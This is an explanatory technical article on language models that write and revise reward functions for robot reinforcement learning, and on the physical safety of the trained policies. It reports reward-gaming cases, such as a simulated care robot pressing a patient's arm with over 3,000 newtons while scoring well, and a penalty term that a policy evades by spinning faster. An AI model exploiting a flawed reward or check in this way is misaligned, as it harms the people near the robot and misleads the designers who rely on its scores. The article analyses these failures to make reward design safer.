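# Reward functions revised by language models in reinforcement learning, and the physical safety of the behaviour they produce

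## Background: rewards, safety constraints and language models that write rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades the result, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, grasp and assemble things, because the correct movements are very hard to write out by hand. They still have to write the grading rule, called the reward function. Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models to write the reward function as computer code, then revise it after reading a report on how the trained robot performed. A robot trained this way can hurt someone even if its reward function looks sensible.

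### A robot arm that scratches an itch

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of simulated care tasks that includes feeding, tooth brushing and bed bathing. In the scratching task, a target appears at a random spot on a person's right arm. The robot has to bring its tool to that spot, press with 3 newtons of force (about the weight of a 300-gram object) and move the tool at 0.1 metres per second. Suppose a care home also requires that the robot never press harder than some fixed limit, however well it scratches.

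The *state* is everything about the scene at one instant that matters for the next, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the person's arm and any contact between the two. The *action* is the robot's command at that instant, here seven numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at its seven joints. The *dynamics*, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, are the physics that turn a state and an action into the next state. They include mass, friction, contact and delay, and in Assistax a simulator called MuJoCo MJX computes them. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. Run the policy for one episode, add up the rewards, and the total is the *return*:

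$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward function, $t$ counts time steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. (Hinckeldey and colleagues also train the simulated person, who can lift an arm to help. From the robot's side, that person belongs to the dynamics.)

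Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, that the equations governing a robot's motion change abruptly when its tool goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking to or sliding along a surface. A command to move to a position slightly inside a stiff surface produces a large force. Two policies can therefore follow almost the same path but press with very different amounts of force.

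### Reward, fitness and safety constraint

The policy learns only from the reward, but the people who commissioned the robot judge the finished policy by how well it scratches, which is its *fitness*. They also require that it never press too hard, which is a *safety constraint*.

| | In the scratching task | Its job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward function | Points at each step for nearing the target and, once there, for the right force and speed | The policy learns to maximise it |
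| Fitness | Share of time steps on which the tool is at the target and a condition on contact force holds | The designer uses it to choose between reward functions |
| Safety constraint | Contact force below the limit at every step | It holds regardless of reward and fitness |

The fitness measure in the table comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), in which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh compare automated reward-writing methods. Assistax also includes a hand-written reward, the *reference reward*, which the comparison withholds from the language model. The categories overlap in practice, because most of the methods compared on Assistax use a reward function in place of fitness during the search. They choose between candidates by the return that each trained policy earns under the reference reward.

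The best reward function is not always the fitness measure itself, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed with a small example in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. Their simulated animal lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the animal is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a penalty of 0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, and some reward functions rewarded quenched thirst so highly that the animal was seldom thirsty but still ended with low fitness.

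Singh and colleagues built the example to illustrate their general definition of the best reward. In the notation of later work, the *reward design problem* is

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning procedure produces in environment $M$ when it trains on $R$, and $F$ is fitness. In words: choose the reward whose trained policy has the highest expected fitness. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, carried the problem over to language models by making $R$ a program and supplying the task as a written description.

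Singh and colleagues applied $F$ to the agent's whole history of learning, including its mistakes, whereas Ma and colleagues apply it to a trained policy. This difference matters for safety because a robot that struck someone forty times during training would score no lower under Ma and colleagues' version, provided its trained policy was gentle.

Neither version contains a safety term unless the designer puts one into $F$. If $F$ omits contact force, a gentle policy and a violent one can score the same. Including force may not help much. Episodes in the Assistax comparison last 1,000 steps, so one step at a dangerous force lowers a fitness measured as a share of steps by at most 0.001. The expectation then averages over episodes, which further reduces the effect of rare accidents.

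A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) gives safety its own place in the problem. It adds a *cost function* $c$, separate from the reward, that records violations, and a budget $d$ for them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

For the scratching arm, $c$ could be 1 on every step where the force exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The budget limits the average cost across episodes, not the cost of each one. Without discounting, $d = 1$ permits an average of one violating step per episode, so a policy that violates the limit on 100 steps in one of every 100 episodes also satisfies the budget. Only $d = 0$ excludes violations. A simple count also treats a force one newton over the limit the same as a force a thousand newtons over it. Zhang and colleagues define physical safety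 in more detail, as an envelope over time that bounds the force's size, rate of change and impulse, with separate limits for fragile regions.

A penalty is subtracted from the reward, so a policy can still score higher by committing a violation if the violation earns more than the penalty removes. A constraint measures violations separately from the reward, so extra reward cannot offset them. A safety filter leaves the learning objective unchanged. It sits between the policy and the motors and replaces an action when a model of the system predicts a violation.

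*ContactRL* (2025) trains an arm to take an object from a person's hand. Its reward includes a penalty for force above a discomfort threshold and a bonus of 500 for reaching the object, so how well the policy respects the threshold depends partly on the size of the penalty relative to the bonus. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), on industrial assembly, instead caps the force in a fixed layer outside the learned policy and lowers the cap once the robot touches something.

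### Why designers turned to language models

People who write rewards by hand mostly work by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same method in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process. These authors wrote a weighted sum, trained on it, and changed the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably.

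Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people, 17 of them doctoral students, an hour to write a reward and train an agent on a version of the hungry-thirsty grid. Of these participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that the policy that maximised it was not the one that best kept hunger away. Many of these failures depended on the layout of the grid. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were valid, compared with 47 per cent when food and water were in opposite corners.

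Overfitting was also common. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had earlier tried a reward that did markedly better than the one they submitted when used with at least one standard learning algorithm.

The invalid rewards arose mainly because participants misunderstood how rewards add up. Most scored each situation by how good it seemed, but the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. One participant thought it better to be hungry than thirsty and gave a reward of 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

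A one-hour exercise on a toy grid cannot establish how often a professional robotics team would fail. But these participants had only four numbers to choose, and a reward for a seven-jointed arm can go wrong in many more ways. The dependence on layout also fits an earlier argument in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). Designers check a reward against the scenarios they have in mind, and optimising the same reward in a new setting, such as unfamiliar terrain, may produce behaviour they never wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a complete statement of it.

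Researchers were automating reward design before they used language models for it. The earlier methods either needed many training runs or worked only within a family of rewards specified in advance. A language model can read the task description and the simulator's source code, write a plausible reward straight away, and use comments written in ordinary prose. Ma and colleagues reported that rewards written by GPT-4 in their Eureka system beat expert-written ones on most of 29 simulated tasks, and many papers followed.

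The process is still trial and error, but a language model replaces the human designer and makes more attempts. A reward that it adjusts until the score rises can still be overfit to one simulator and one learning algorithm.

### When the reward changes, and who bears the risk

*Reward revision* covers any change that a language model makes to a reward function after seeing evidence about the policy. A *behaviour discrepancy* is a gap between what the trained policy does and what the task description and safety constraints require, despite a high reward or fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports an example from the scratching task, in which a policy trained on a machine-written reward earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, a thousand times the target force. The Assistax simulator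 models bodies as rigid, simple shapes, so this figure does not predict the force on a real arm, but the paper rates it as enough to cause severe pain.

Who is exposed to such a force depends on when the reward is revised. Most published methods revise it *between training runs*: the language model proposes rewards, a policy trains to completion under each, and the model receives the results before it writes again. This usually happens in simulation, where the designer risks wasted computing time and a mistaken conclusion. The first person to stand next to the real robot is at physical risk only if the discrepancy has got past every earlier check. Runs are not always independent. ROSKA, a method described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, starts each new policy from a blend of the previous best policy and random values, so behaviour learned under a discarded reward can persist.

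Revision *during a run* changes the reward while the agent is still learning. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proposed an early form that uses experience from the agent's own lifetime to improve its reward, without a language model. In the more recent LaRes, several agents learn side by side under different rewards and share their experience. From time to time a language model rewrites the less successful rewards, and the agents using them restart from a copy of the best agent. In simulation, the designer faces much the same risks as before. On a physical robot, the machine, the workpiece and nearby staff are at risk immediately, because a policy that is still exploring can easily produce destructive contact forces, as *SHaRe-RL* warns for assembly work. The designer also has no finished policy to examine before the new reward takes effect.

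*After deployment*, a revised reward can change a robot's behaviour while it is working among people. In Language to Rewards, a 2023 system, a person types a correction, the language model changes the weights of predefined reward terms, and a planner immediately computes new motions from them, with no policy training in between. If a care home robot worked this way, earlier tests would no longer cover its behaviour after a correction, and the patient would bear the risk, possibly without knowing that anything had changed.

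## Revising the reward between training runs

Most methods that revise a reward between training runs follow the cycle that Ma and colleagues introduced with Eureka. In each round, the language model writes a batch of reward functions, and it next revises the one with the best fitness score.

### One cycle of Eureka

The first prompt contains an instruction to act as a reward engineer, a short description of the task (such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible), and an excerpt from the simulator's source code. A script trims the code to the part that computes what the policy observes, leaving out the hand-written reward. The prompt also restricts the model to variables that the environment already has. If those do not include contact force, the model cannot penalise force directly, even if gentleness is part of the task description.

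Each program has to return the total reward and the value of every term in it. Eureka uses these separate values later to report on the training.

Ma and colleagues used an early version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0314, and sampled 16 programs per round. Some programs crash, so Eureka relies on enough of the others running. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, later found that 17 per cent of Eureka's programs failed to run, compared with 48 per cent for Text2Reward, an early system that shows the model a simplified description of the environment instead of its source code. Even at 48 per cent, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is below 1 in 100,000.

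One policy then trains under each working program, using the standard algorithm PPO with the settings that suited the hand-written rewards. Each policy gets a fitness score. For an arm opening a cabinet, fitness is 1 when the door is open past a set point and 0 otherwise. For the humanoid, it is progress towards a target. None of the 29 fitness functions in the Eureka experiments measures force.

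The best program goes back to the model with a block of numbers. These give the value of each reward term at regular points during training, along with the fitness and the length of the episodes. In one humanoid run, the speed term climbed from about 1 to 204 while the posture term stayed near 3.3. The prompt includes advice on reading such numbers:

- If success stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
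- If a term barely changes, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

In the humanoid run, GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

This feedback contains no video or record of the robot's movements, so a dangerous force would show up only if a reward term or the fitness function already measured it.

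Eureka runs this cycle for five rounds, keeping only the latest round's best program and its numbers in the prompt. It then repeats the search from scratch four more times. At 16 programs a round, that makes up to 400 training runs for one task.

### What the model changes

The program below simplifies an example from Eureka, in which a robotic hand turns an object to a target orientation.

```python
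def reward(rotation_error, fingertip_distance, spin_speed):
    rotation = exp(-20 * rotation_error)
    distance = fingertip_distance
    return rotation + distance
```

The first term is 1 when the object is at the target orientation and shrinks as the error grows. After several revisions the program looks like this:

```python
def reward(rotation_error, fingertip_distance, spin_speed):
    rotation = exp(-30 * rotation_error)        # new coefficient
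    distance = exp(-10 * fingertip_distance)    # new functional form
    spin = 0                                    # new term
    if spin_speed > 0.5:
        spin = exp(-5 * (spin_speed - 0.5))
    return 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * spin
```

Changing the *coefficient* from 20 to 30 makes the reward fall off faster as the object turns away from its target. Changing the *functional form* smooths the distance term and also makes it reward the hand for bringing its fingertips closer to the object. The first version added the distance itself, so it rewarded the hand for keeping them away.

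The *new term* is meant to discourage fast spinning, but its exponential form makes the penalty shrink as speed rises above the threshold of 0.5. The penalty is 0.2 just above the threshold and about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so a policy can avoid nearly all of it by spinning the object faster.

In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 described the same formula, with different numbers, as a penalty for large angular velocities, and fitness rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Fitness on that task counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row, so it could not expose the mistake. Someone reviewing a reward for a physical system should calculate each term across the full range of speeds and forces the hardware can produce, rather than relying only on variable names and comments.

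Sun and colleagues give a more obvious example from a door-unlocking task. In its first revision, GPT-4 added a reward term for rotating the lock and noted in a comment that the code was a placeholder. The code ran and was used to train a policy, but the success rate did not improve. The second revision removed the term and added a bonus of 10 for finishing the task, after which the success rate rose sharply.

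### Eight valid rewards for one button

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilds 14 published methods inside one framework, called BIRD, so that researchers can compare them fairly. One example shows a single round of Eureka on a simulated task in which a robot arm presses a button.

The model wrote eight reward functions, with terms for actions such as reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. All eight passed BIRD's checks, which test whether the code defines a function of the right form, uses no forbidden commands, and returns finite numbers when run for one step. A policy then trained under each reward for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts, and the worst never pressed it.

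The checks had established only that the reward programs would run. A team that requested and trained on a single reward could have ended up with the one from which the robot learned nothing. Eureka kept the best of the eight rewards, and the model revised it using the record of how the values of its terms had changed during training.

The search trains only one policy under each reward, so some of the difference between candidates may come from chance in training. For this reason, Ma and colleagues trained five policies under each final reward, but they chose between intermediate rewards using only one training run for each.

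### How reliable the search is

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83 per cent of tasks (24 of 29). In their detailed results, they describe Eureka as matching or exceeding the expert reward on those 24, so the headline figure appears to include ties. It also reflects the best of five restarts.

"Eureka: Human-Level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models" tested the value of the feedback given to the language model by removing the separate reward terms and leaving only the fitness scores. The normalised score, which measures improvement relative to the hand-written reward, fell by 28.6 per cent on average across nine of the tasks. Two rounds of 16 programs also did better than a single round of 32.

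A later replication gives a less flattering picture of a typical search. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, alongside their own system, LEARN-Opt. Each search used five rounds of eight candidates. They then trained new policies under every final reward, using four random seeds that the search had not used. (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run.)

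| Task and measure | Hand-written reward | Eureka, average of ten | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
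| Pole balancing, squared angle error (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |

On all five tasks, each system's average result was worse than that of the hand-written reward, which is what Cardenoso and Caarls mean when they write that the average candidate fails. For each system, the best of ten searches beat the hand-written reward on four of the five tasks.

The best-of-ten columns overstate both systems' performance, because Cardenoso and Caarls picked the winners using the same test scores that the table reports. A team following their advice to run many searches should choose the winner on one set of seeds and measure it on another. The two scores can differ greatly. With LEARN-Opt's best cabinet reward, the robot held the drawer open on 82 per cent of steps with the seed used during the search, but on only 52 per cent with new seeds.

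These experiments used gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, and a stronger one might do better on average. Cardenoso and Caarls also ran LEARN-Opt with several other models, including gemini-2.5-flash, and the average still fell below the hand-written reward in nearly every case.

### Six methods with the same training budget

The BIRD comparison uses a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to write every reward. It runs six published methods on up to 21 tasks. Five of the methods get eight candidates per round for five rounds, or 40 training runs per search. CARD, Sun and colleagues' system, writes one reward at a time and gets only four training runs, so its lower scores are not a fair test of its design.

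REvolve did best overall. It keeps several separate populations of reward functions and creates new functions by altering or combining existing ones. It fell behind only on a set of humanoid tasks, where the Reward Design Agent, which uses a vision-language model as its judge, scored higher. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, CARD and the Reward Design Agent. They used nine tasks, none of which scores the robot on force. Only four choices clearly helped:

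- Score the policy as it was when it earned the most under its own reward, which may be before the end of training.
- Give the language model a summary of the evaluation results.
- Use task success as the fitness measure.
- Show the model the last four exchanges in the search.

With 30 comparisons, one of the four could have come out ahead by chance. Feedback on individual reward terms, which had seemed very valuable in Eureka, was not among them. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not establish whether newer models need this feedback less. The values of each term still seem worth recording, because they take almost no effort to collect and help a person see which term a policy is exploiting.

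Later rounds brought smaller gains. The paper suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. The researchers also measured how closely each round's best reward resembled an expert's reference reward. Across 40 combinations of method and task from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the rewards moved significantly closer to the reference in one case and further away in ten. This resemblance had almost no relation to how well a reward's policy scored, so an engineer cannot use it to judge a revised reward.

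### Where the fitness score should come from

The fitness score determines which reward functions the search keeps, so it is the most important choice in the loop. The simplest option is for an engineer to write a measure of success. Anyone can inspect it, it stays the same throughout the search, and it can include physical quantities such as peak force. But the search won't select for anything the engineer leaves out.

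In LEARN-Opt, the language model writes the measure instead. It reads a plain-language description of the robot and the task, then writes three separate programs that rank the policies, and a majority vote picks the winner. This helps when nobody knows how to express success as a formula. But when Cardenoso and Caarls replaced the model's measures with their own, the four-legged robot's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01. The quadcopter's average distance from its goal also fell from 0.75 to 0.46, though pole balancing got slightly worse.

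People can also compare videos of the trained policies. REvolve was designed to use these comparisons for tasks like driving, where good behaviour is hard to quantify, but the BIRD comparison replaced the human judgements with reference rewards or success rates. Ma and colleagues similarly replaced Eureka's automatic feedback with comments from a person watching a humanoid run. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred the resulting gait, which was slower but more stable. People can notice problems that no one thought to measure, but someone has to watch every round and cannot see how hard a robot is pressing.

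A vision-language model can use the videos to select rewards instead. ERA-U, which the BIRD researchers assembled from simple design choices, works this way and still outranked every published method except REvolve. However, the rankings are based on benchmark scores, which the paper's human raters often disagreed with on care and humanoid tasks.

For a robot that can hurt someone, the safest starting point is a written measure that includes the relevant forces and speeds. People can then check for what the measure leaves out. If it covers only task success, a larger search gives the system more chances to find a reward that leads the robot to succeed by dangerous means.

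### How to spend the training runs

BIRD tested how the number of candidates per round affects Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks, with a fixed total of 16 candidates split into anything from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven tasks. On three harder ones, a single round of 16 did worst, which suggests that feedback is most useful when the first attempts fail. Shrinking or growing the rounds over time changed average success by no more than 0.03 compared with equal rounds.

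Costs vary a great deal between methods.

| Search | Rewards written | Training runs | Reported or implied cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka, as published | 16 per round, 5 rounds, 5 restarts | Up to 400 per task | Less than a day per restart on eight A100 GPUs |
| CARD, as published | 1 at a time, 2 revisions | At most 3 | About 14,000 tokens, against 663,000 for Eureka |
| BIRD comparison, care tasks | 8 per round, 5 rounds | 40 | About 7.5 hours on one H200 GPU |
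| BIRD comparison, humanoid tasks | 8 per round, 5 rounds | 40 | About 24 hours on one H200 GPU |

The GPU hours in the last two rows are averages calculated from the paper's totals. The full comparison used about 2.2 billion tokens over roughly 1,500 searches, or around 1.5 million per search. If a single search often fails, as Cardenoso and Caarls found, a realistic compute budget has to allow for several.

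A team must also decide how many rewards to carry forward. Eureka is *greedy*, meaning that it revises only the best reward from the previous round. This is easy to follow and leaves a clear record of what changed. A *population* search such as REvolve keeps several rewards, so one poor training run need not eliminate a promising idea. REvolve's strong results favour this approach, but adding a population to the simpler methods did not clearly help them, so REvolve's advantage may come from some other part of its design.

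Whichever search a team uses, the team should keep the best reward found so far and return to it if later revisions do worse. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, success dropped considerably on two tasks, pressing a handle and turning a tap, after a third revision. They suspect that the language model had already found a good reward and then introduced unwanted changes.

### Rejecting rewards before training

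Because training is the expensive step, some methods try to reject bad rewards first. CARD stores recordings of earlier attempts and labels each one a success or a failure. When the model writes a new reward, CARD uses it to rescore the recordings. Ideally, every success should earn more than every failure:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \bar{r}(\tau) \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \bar{r}(\tau)$$

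Here $\tau$ is one recorded attempt and $\bar{r}(\tau)$ is its discounted reward divided by its number of steps. Successful attempts often end early, so without this division a failed attempt could earn more just by lasting longer. In practice CARD accepts a reward if it ranks successes above failures with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Otherwise, CARD skips the training run and shows the model an example of what went wrong.

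This check can work against safety. Suppose that in one recording the scratching robot reaches the itch but presses dangerously hard, and in another it misses but stays gentle. A reward with a strong force penalty should rank the gentle miss higher, but CARD would count that as a mistake because its labels record only whether the robot finished the task. With enough recordings like these, CARD would reject the safer reward before any policy had trained on it. A team using this kind of check should label every attempt that breaks a safety constraint as a failure.

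Screening can also be useless. While developing their method, the BIRD researchers tested whether each new reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random movements. The test rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and they eventually removed it. This comparison is too easy to separate good rewards from bad ones. A safety check needs harder comparisons, such as two successful attempts that differ only in how much force the robot used.

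## Changing the reward during training or after deployment

When each reward trains a new policy from scratch, a bad reward does no lasting damage, because the search discards the policy along with the reward. But a policy whose reward changes during training or after deployment still carries the effects of every earlier reward it trained on.

### What an old reward leaves behind

Many learning algorithms, including PPO, train a second network called the *critic* alongside the policy. The critic predicts the return that the policy will collect from each state, and the policy shifts towards actions that turn out better than predicted. When the reward changes, the critic's predictions are out of date because they still estimate returns under the old reward.

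Suppose the scratching robot earns 10 points for reaching the patient's arm, and a language model then adds a penalty of 30 for contact above the force limit. The correct prediction just before a fast impact drops from 10 to −20. The critic still predicts 10, so it rates a fast approach as a good choice until the robot has hit the arm often enough to correct the prediction.

Some algorithms, such as SAC, learn from a stored buffer of earlier steps, each saved with the reward it earned. After a revision, the buffer mixes rewards from two functions. *LaRes*, in which several agents learn side by side under different rewards, solves this by scoring every stored step under every reward function and recalculating the scores when the language model rewrites one. It also rescales the rewards and constrains the policies' parameters to stop a policy from collapsing after a change.

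Recalculation works only if the buffer holds every variable that the new reward uses. If the recordings leave out contact force, a new force penalty can't be applied to them. The buffer also contains only what earlier policies did. If none of them pressed gently, the new reward may score the violent presses accurately, but it will have no gentle ones to score.

A policy can also keep a habit after the reward for it is removed. For example, an early reward function might give points for touching the arm, and the robot might learn to lean on it. If a later revision removes those points without adding a penalty, training does little to discourage leaning. Someone who reads only the current reward program will not find out where the habit came from, so a team needs to keep every reward function used to train the policy, in order.

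### Inheriting part of an old policy

ROSKA deliberately carries old behaviour forward. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, argue that training from scratch wastes time on relearning basic movements. Copying the old policy whole has its own problem, because a fully trained network can be slow to learn anything new. ROSKA therefore mixes the weights of the best previous policy with random ones:

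$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

For each new reward, ROSKA tests 12 values of $\alpha$ in short training runs of 200 epochs, using a statistical model to pick promising values after the first six. It trains the resulting policies a little longer, then trains the best one for a further 2,500 epochs.

The scores below measure task success, as an average and standard deviation.

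| Share of the old policy kept | Four-legged robot | Humanoid | Robotic hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.25 ± 1.31 | 7.24 ± 0.64 | 9.56 ± 2.17 |
| Half | 11.00 ± 0.71 | 8.13 ± 1.47 | 15.90 ± 2.25 |
| All | 11.06 ± 1.13 | 6.24 ± 3.76 | 21.58 ± 5.10 |
| Chosen by ROSKA | 12.07 ± 0.60 | 9.10 ± 1.06 | 24.34 ± 2.84 |

Inheritance helped the hand a great deal. On the humanoid, inheriting everything did worse on average than starting again, and the results varied almost six times as much. The gains may not all come from inheritance. The scores in the top row are identical to those that Huang and colleagues report for Eureka, and ROSKA also differs from Eureka in that it keeps requesting batches of rewards until one beats the previous best.

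ROSKA chooses $\alpha$ by task score alone, so a harmful habit persists if it doesn't lower the score. Adding random weights doesn't reliably weaken a habit either, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights. A policy that keeps half of its old weights might press as hard as before, or harder. Anyone who uses inherited policies on a robot should also train one policy from scratch on the final reward and compare how hard each one presses. If only the inherited policy presses too hard, the problem probably came from its earlier training.

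Like ROSKA, the Reward Design Agent in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* starts from an earlier policy, as does ERA-U, which builds on that agent.

### Testing a new reward on a partly trained policy

A reward that is useless early in training can become useful later. Suppose a robot arm has to open a cabinet. If the arm is rewarded only for moving the door, a policy that never touches the handle always gets zero reward and learns nothing. Rewarding the arm for approaching the handle lets it start learning. Once it can grasp the handle reliably, the approach reward helps little, and rewarding door movement becomes more useful.

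Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, built a test around this idea. RHyVE does not write rewards. It takes a few candidates, which may come from a language model, and compares them at several points in training:

1. Save a checkpoint containing the policy, the critic and the state of the learning algorithm.
2. Make a copy for each candidate reward and train it briefly on that reward.
3. Score all the copies on the same measure of task success.
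4. Repeat the comparison, then do the same at later checkpoints.

Because the copies start out identical, differences between them come from the rewards and from chance. Wu and colleagues count a comparison as reliable if the same reward wins at least 75 per cent of the repeats and the lower confidence bound on its lead is above 0.01. If one reward wins throughout, RHyVE uses it for the whole run. If a later winner steadily overtakes an early one, RHyVE switches to the later one. It does not switch when the results are unclear.

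Wu and colleagues compared three hand-written rewards on FrankaCabinet, a simulated cabinet task, at four checkpoints and with four lengths of test run. Only 5 of the 16 combinations of checkpoint and run length gave reliable results, and none of those were at the earliest checkpoint. At checkpoint 1,500, one reward ranked first in test runs of 50 and 100 updates and another ranked first in runs of 400, and all three results passed the reliability test. A reward can therefore rank first reliably in short test runs and still do worse than another in a longer run.

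They then trained full policies, using eight random seeds for each schedule:

| Schedule | Best score during training | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Later reward from the start, with extra training to match the cost of RHyVE's tests | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Early reward for 50 epochs, then the later one | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Early reward for 100 epochs, then the later one | 0.233 | 0.089 |

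Switching after 50 epochs had the highest average, but it beat the later reward alone on only five of the eight seeds. Chance could easily explain the difference in best scores (p = 0.305), and extra training closed most of that gap. Without a switch, however, the policies lost about 90 per cent of their best performance by the end of training.

RHyVE's tests probably did not identify the successful switch. They first became reliable at checkpoint 1,000. Checkpoints and switching times both appear to count training epochs and, if so, the switch happened long before the tests could have justified it.

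With rewards written by a language model, the benefit of switching depended on the batch. Switching at epoch 50 raised the best score from 0.211 to 0.639 in a barely filtered batch, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in a lightly curated one. Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives both 0.298 and 0.125 as the result of the chosen schedule for the curated batch on new seeds. The switch at epoch 50 that scores 0.389 in the main comparison scores 0.185 in a separate experiment, also with eight seeds. These results support testing rewards at more than one stage of training, but they do not establish when to switch.

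Three simple rules that automatically changed the reward in response to recent results scored well below the fixed schedule, with best scores between 0.051 and 0.113. The tests always identified the best reward among three or five candidates, but did so only half the time with ten, so a batch of 16 from Eureka would need to be reduced before testing.

Wu and colleagues state that RHyVE is not "a universal scheduler or a safe-switching guarantee", but that disclaimer is mainly about unstable learning. Their scores don't measure how hard the arm pulls on the cabinet. The same procedure would give a useful early warning if a team recorded peak force for every copy and rejected any reward that raised it. The copies should train in simulation, since each one is a half-trained policy trying out an unproven reward.

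### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of reward change never alters which policy is best. It uses a *potential*, $\Phi(s)$, a number attached to each state, such as how close the tool is to the itch. The robot receives the base reward $r$ plus the discounted change in potential:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

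This is *potential-based shaping*. Add up the bonus over an episode of $T$ steps and nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total bonus reduces to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy has no control over where it starts, so the bonus shifts every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The same holds for endless tasks, because discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Ng and colleagues showed that any bonus without this potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

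A loop of three states shows the difference. The tool can be away from the arm, near it, or at the itch, with potentials of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. From the itch, it can either scratch, which earns 5 points and ends the episode, or move away. An ordinary progress bonus gives 1 point for each move closer and subtracts nothing for moving away. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Move | Progress bonus | Potential-based bonus |
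| --- | --- | --- |
| Away to near | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Near to the itch | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| The itch to away | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Whole loop, discounted | 1.9 | 0 |

Under the progress bonus, going straight to the itch and scratching it is worth 5.95 points, while circling forever is worth about 7.0, so the best policy never scratches. Under the potential-based bonus, circling is worth nothing and scratching is worth 4.05, the same as it would be with no bonus.

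Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change during learning. The bonus becomes $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)$, so the state the robot is leaving keeps the potential it had when the robot arrived. An easy mistake in code is to swap in a new potential and use it for both states. The potentials then don't cancel at that step, which leaves an amount that depends on where the robot was.

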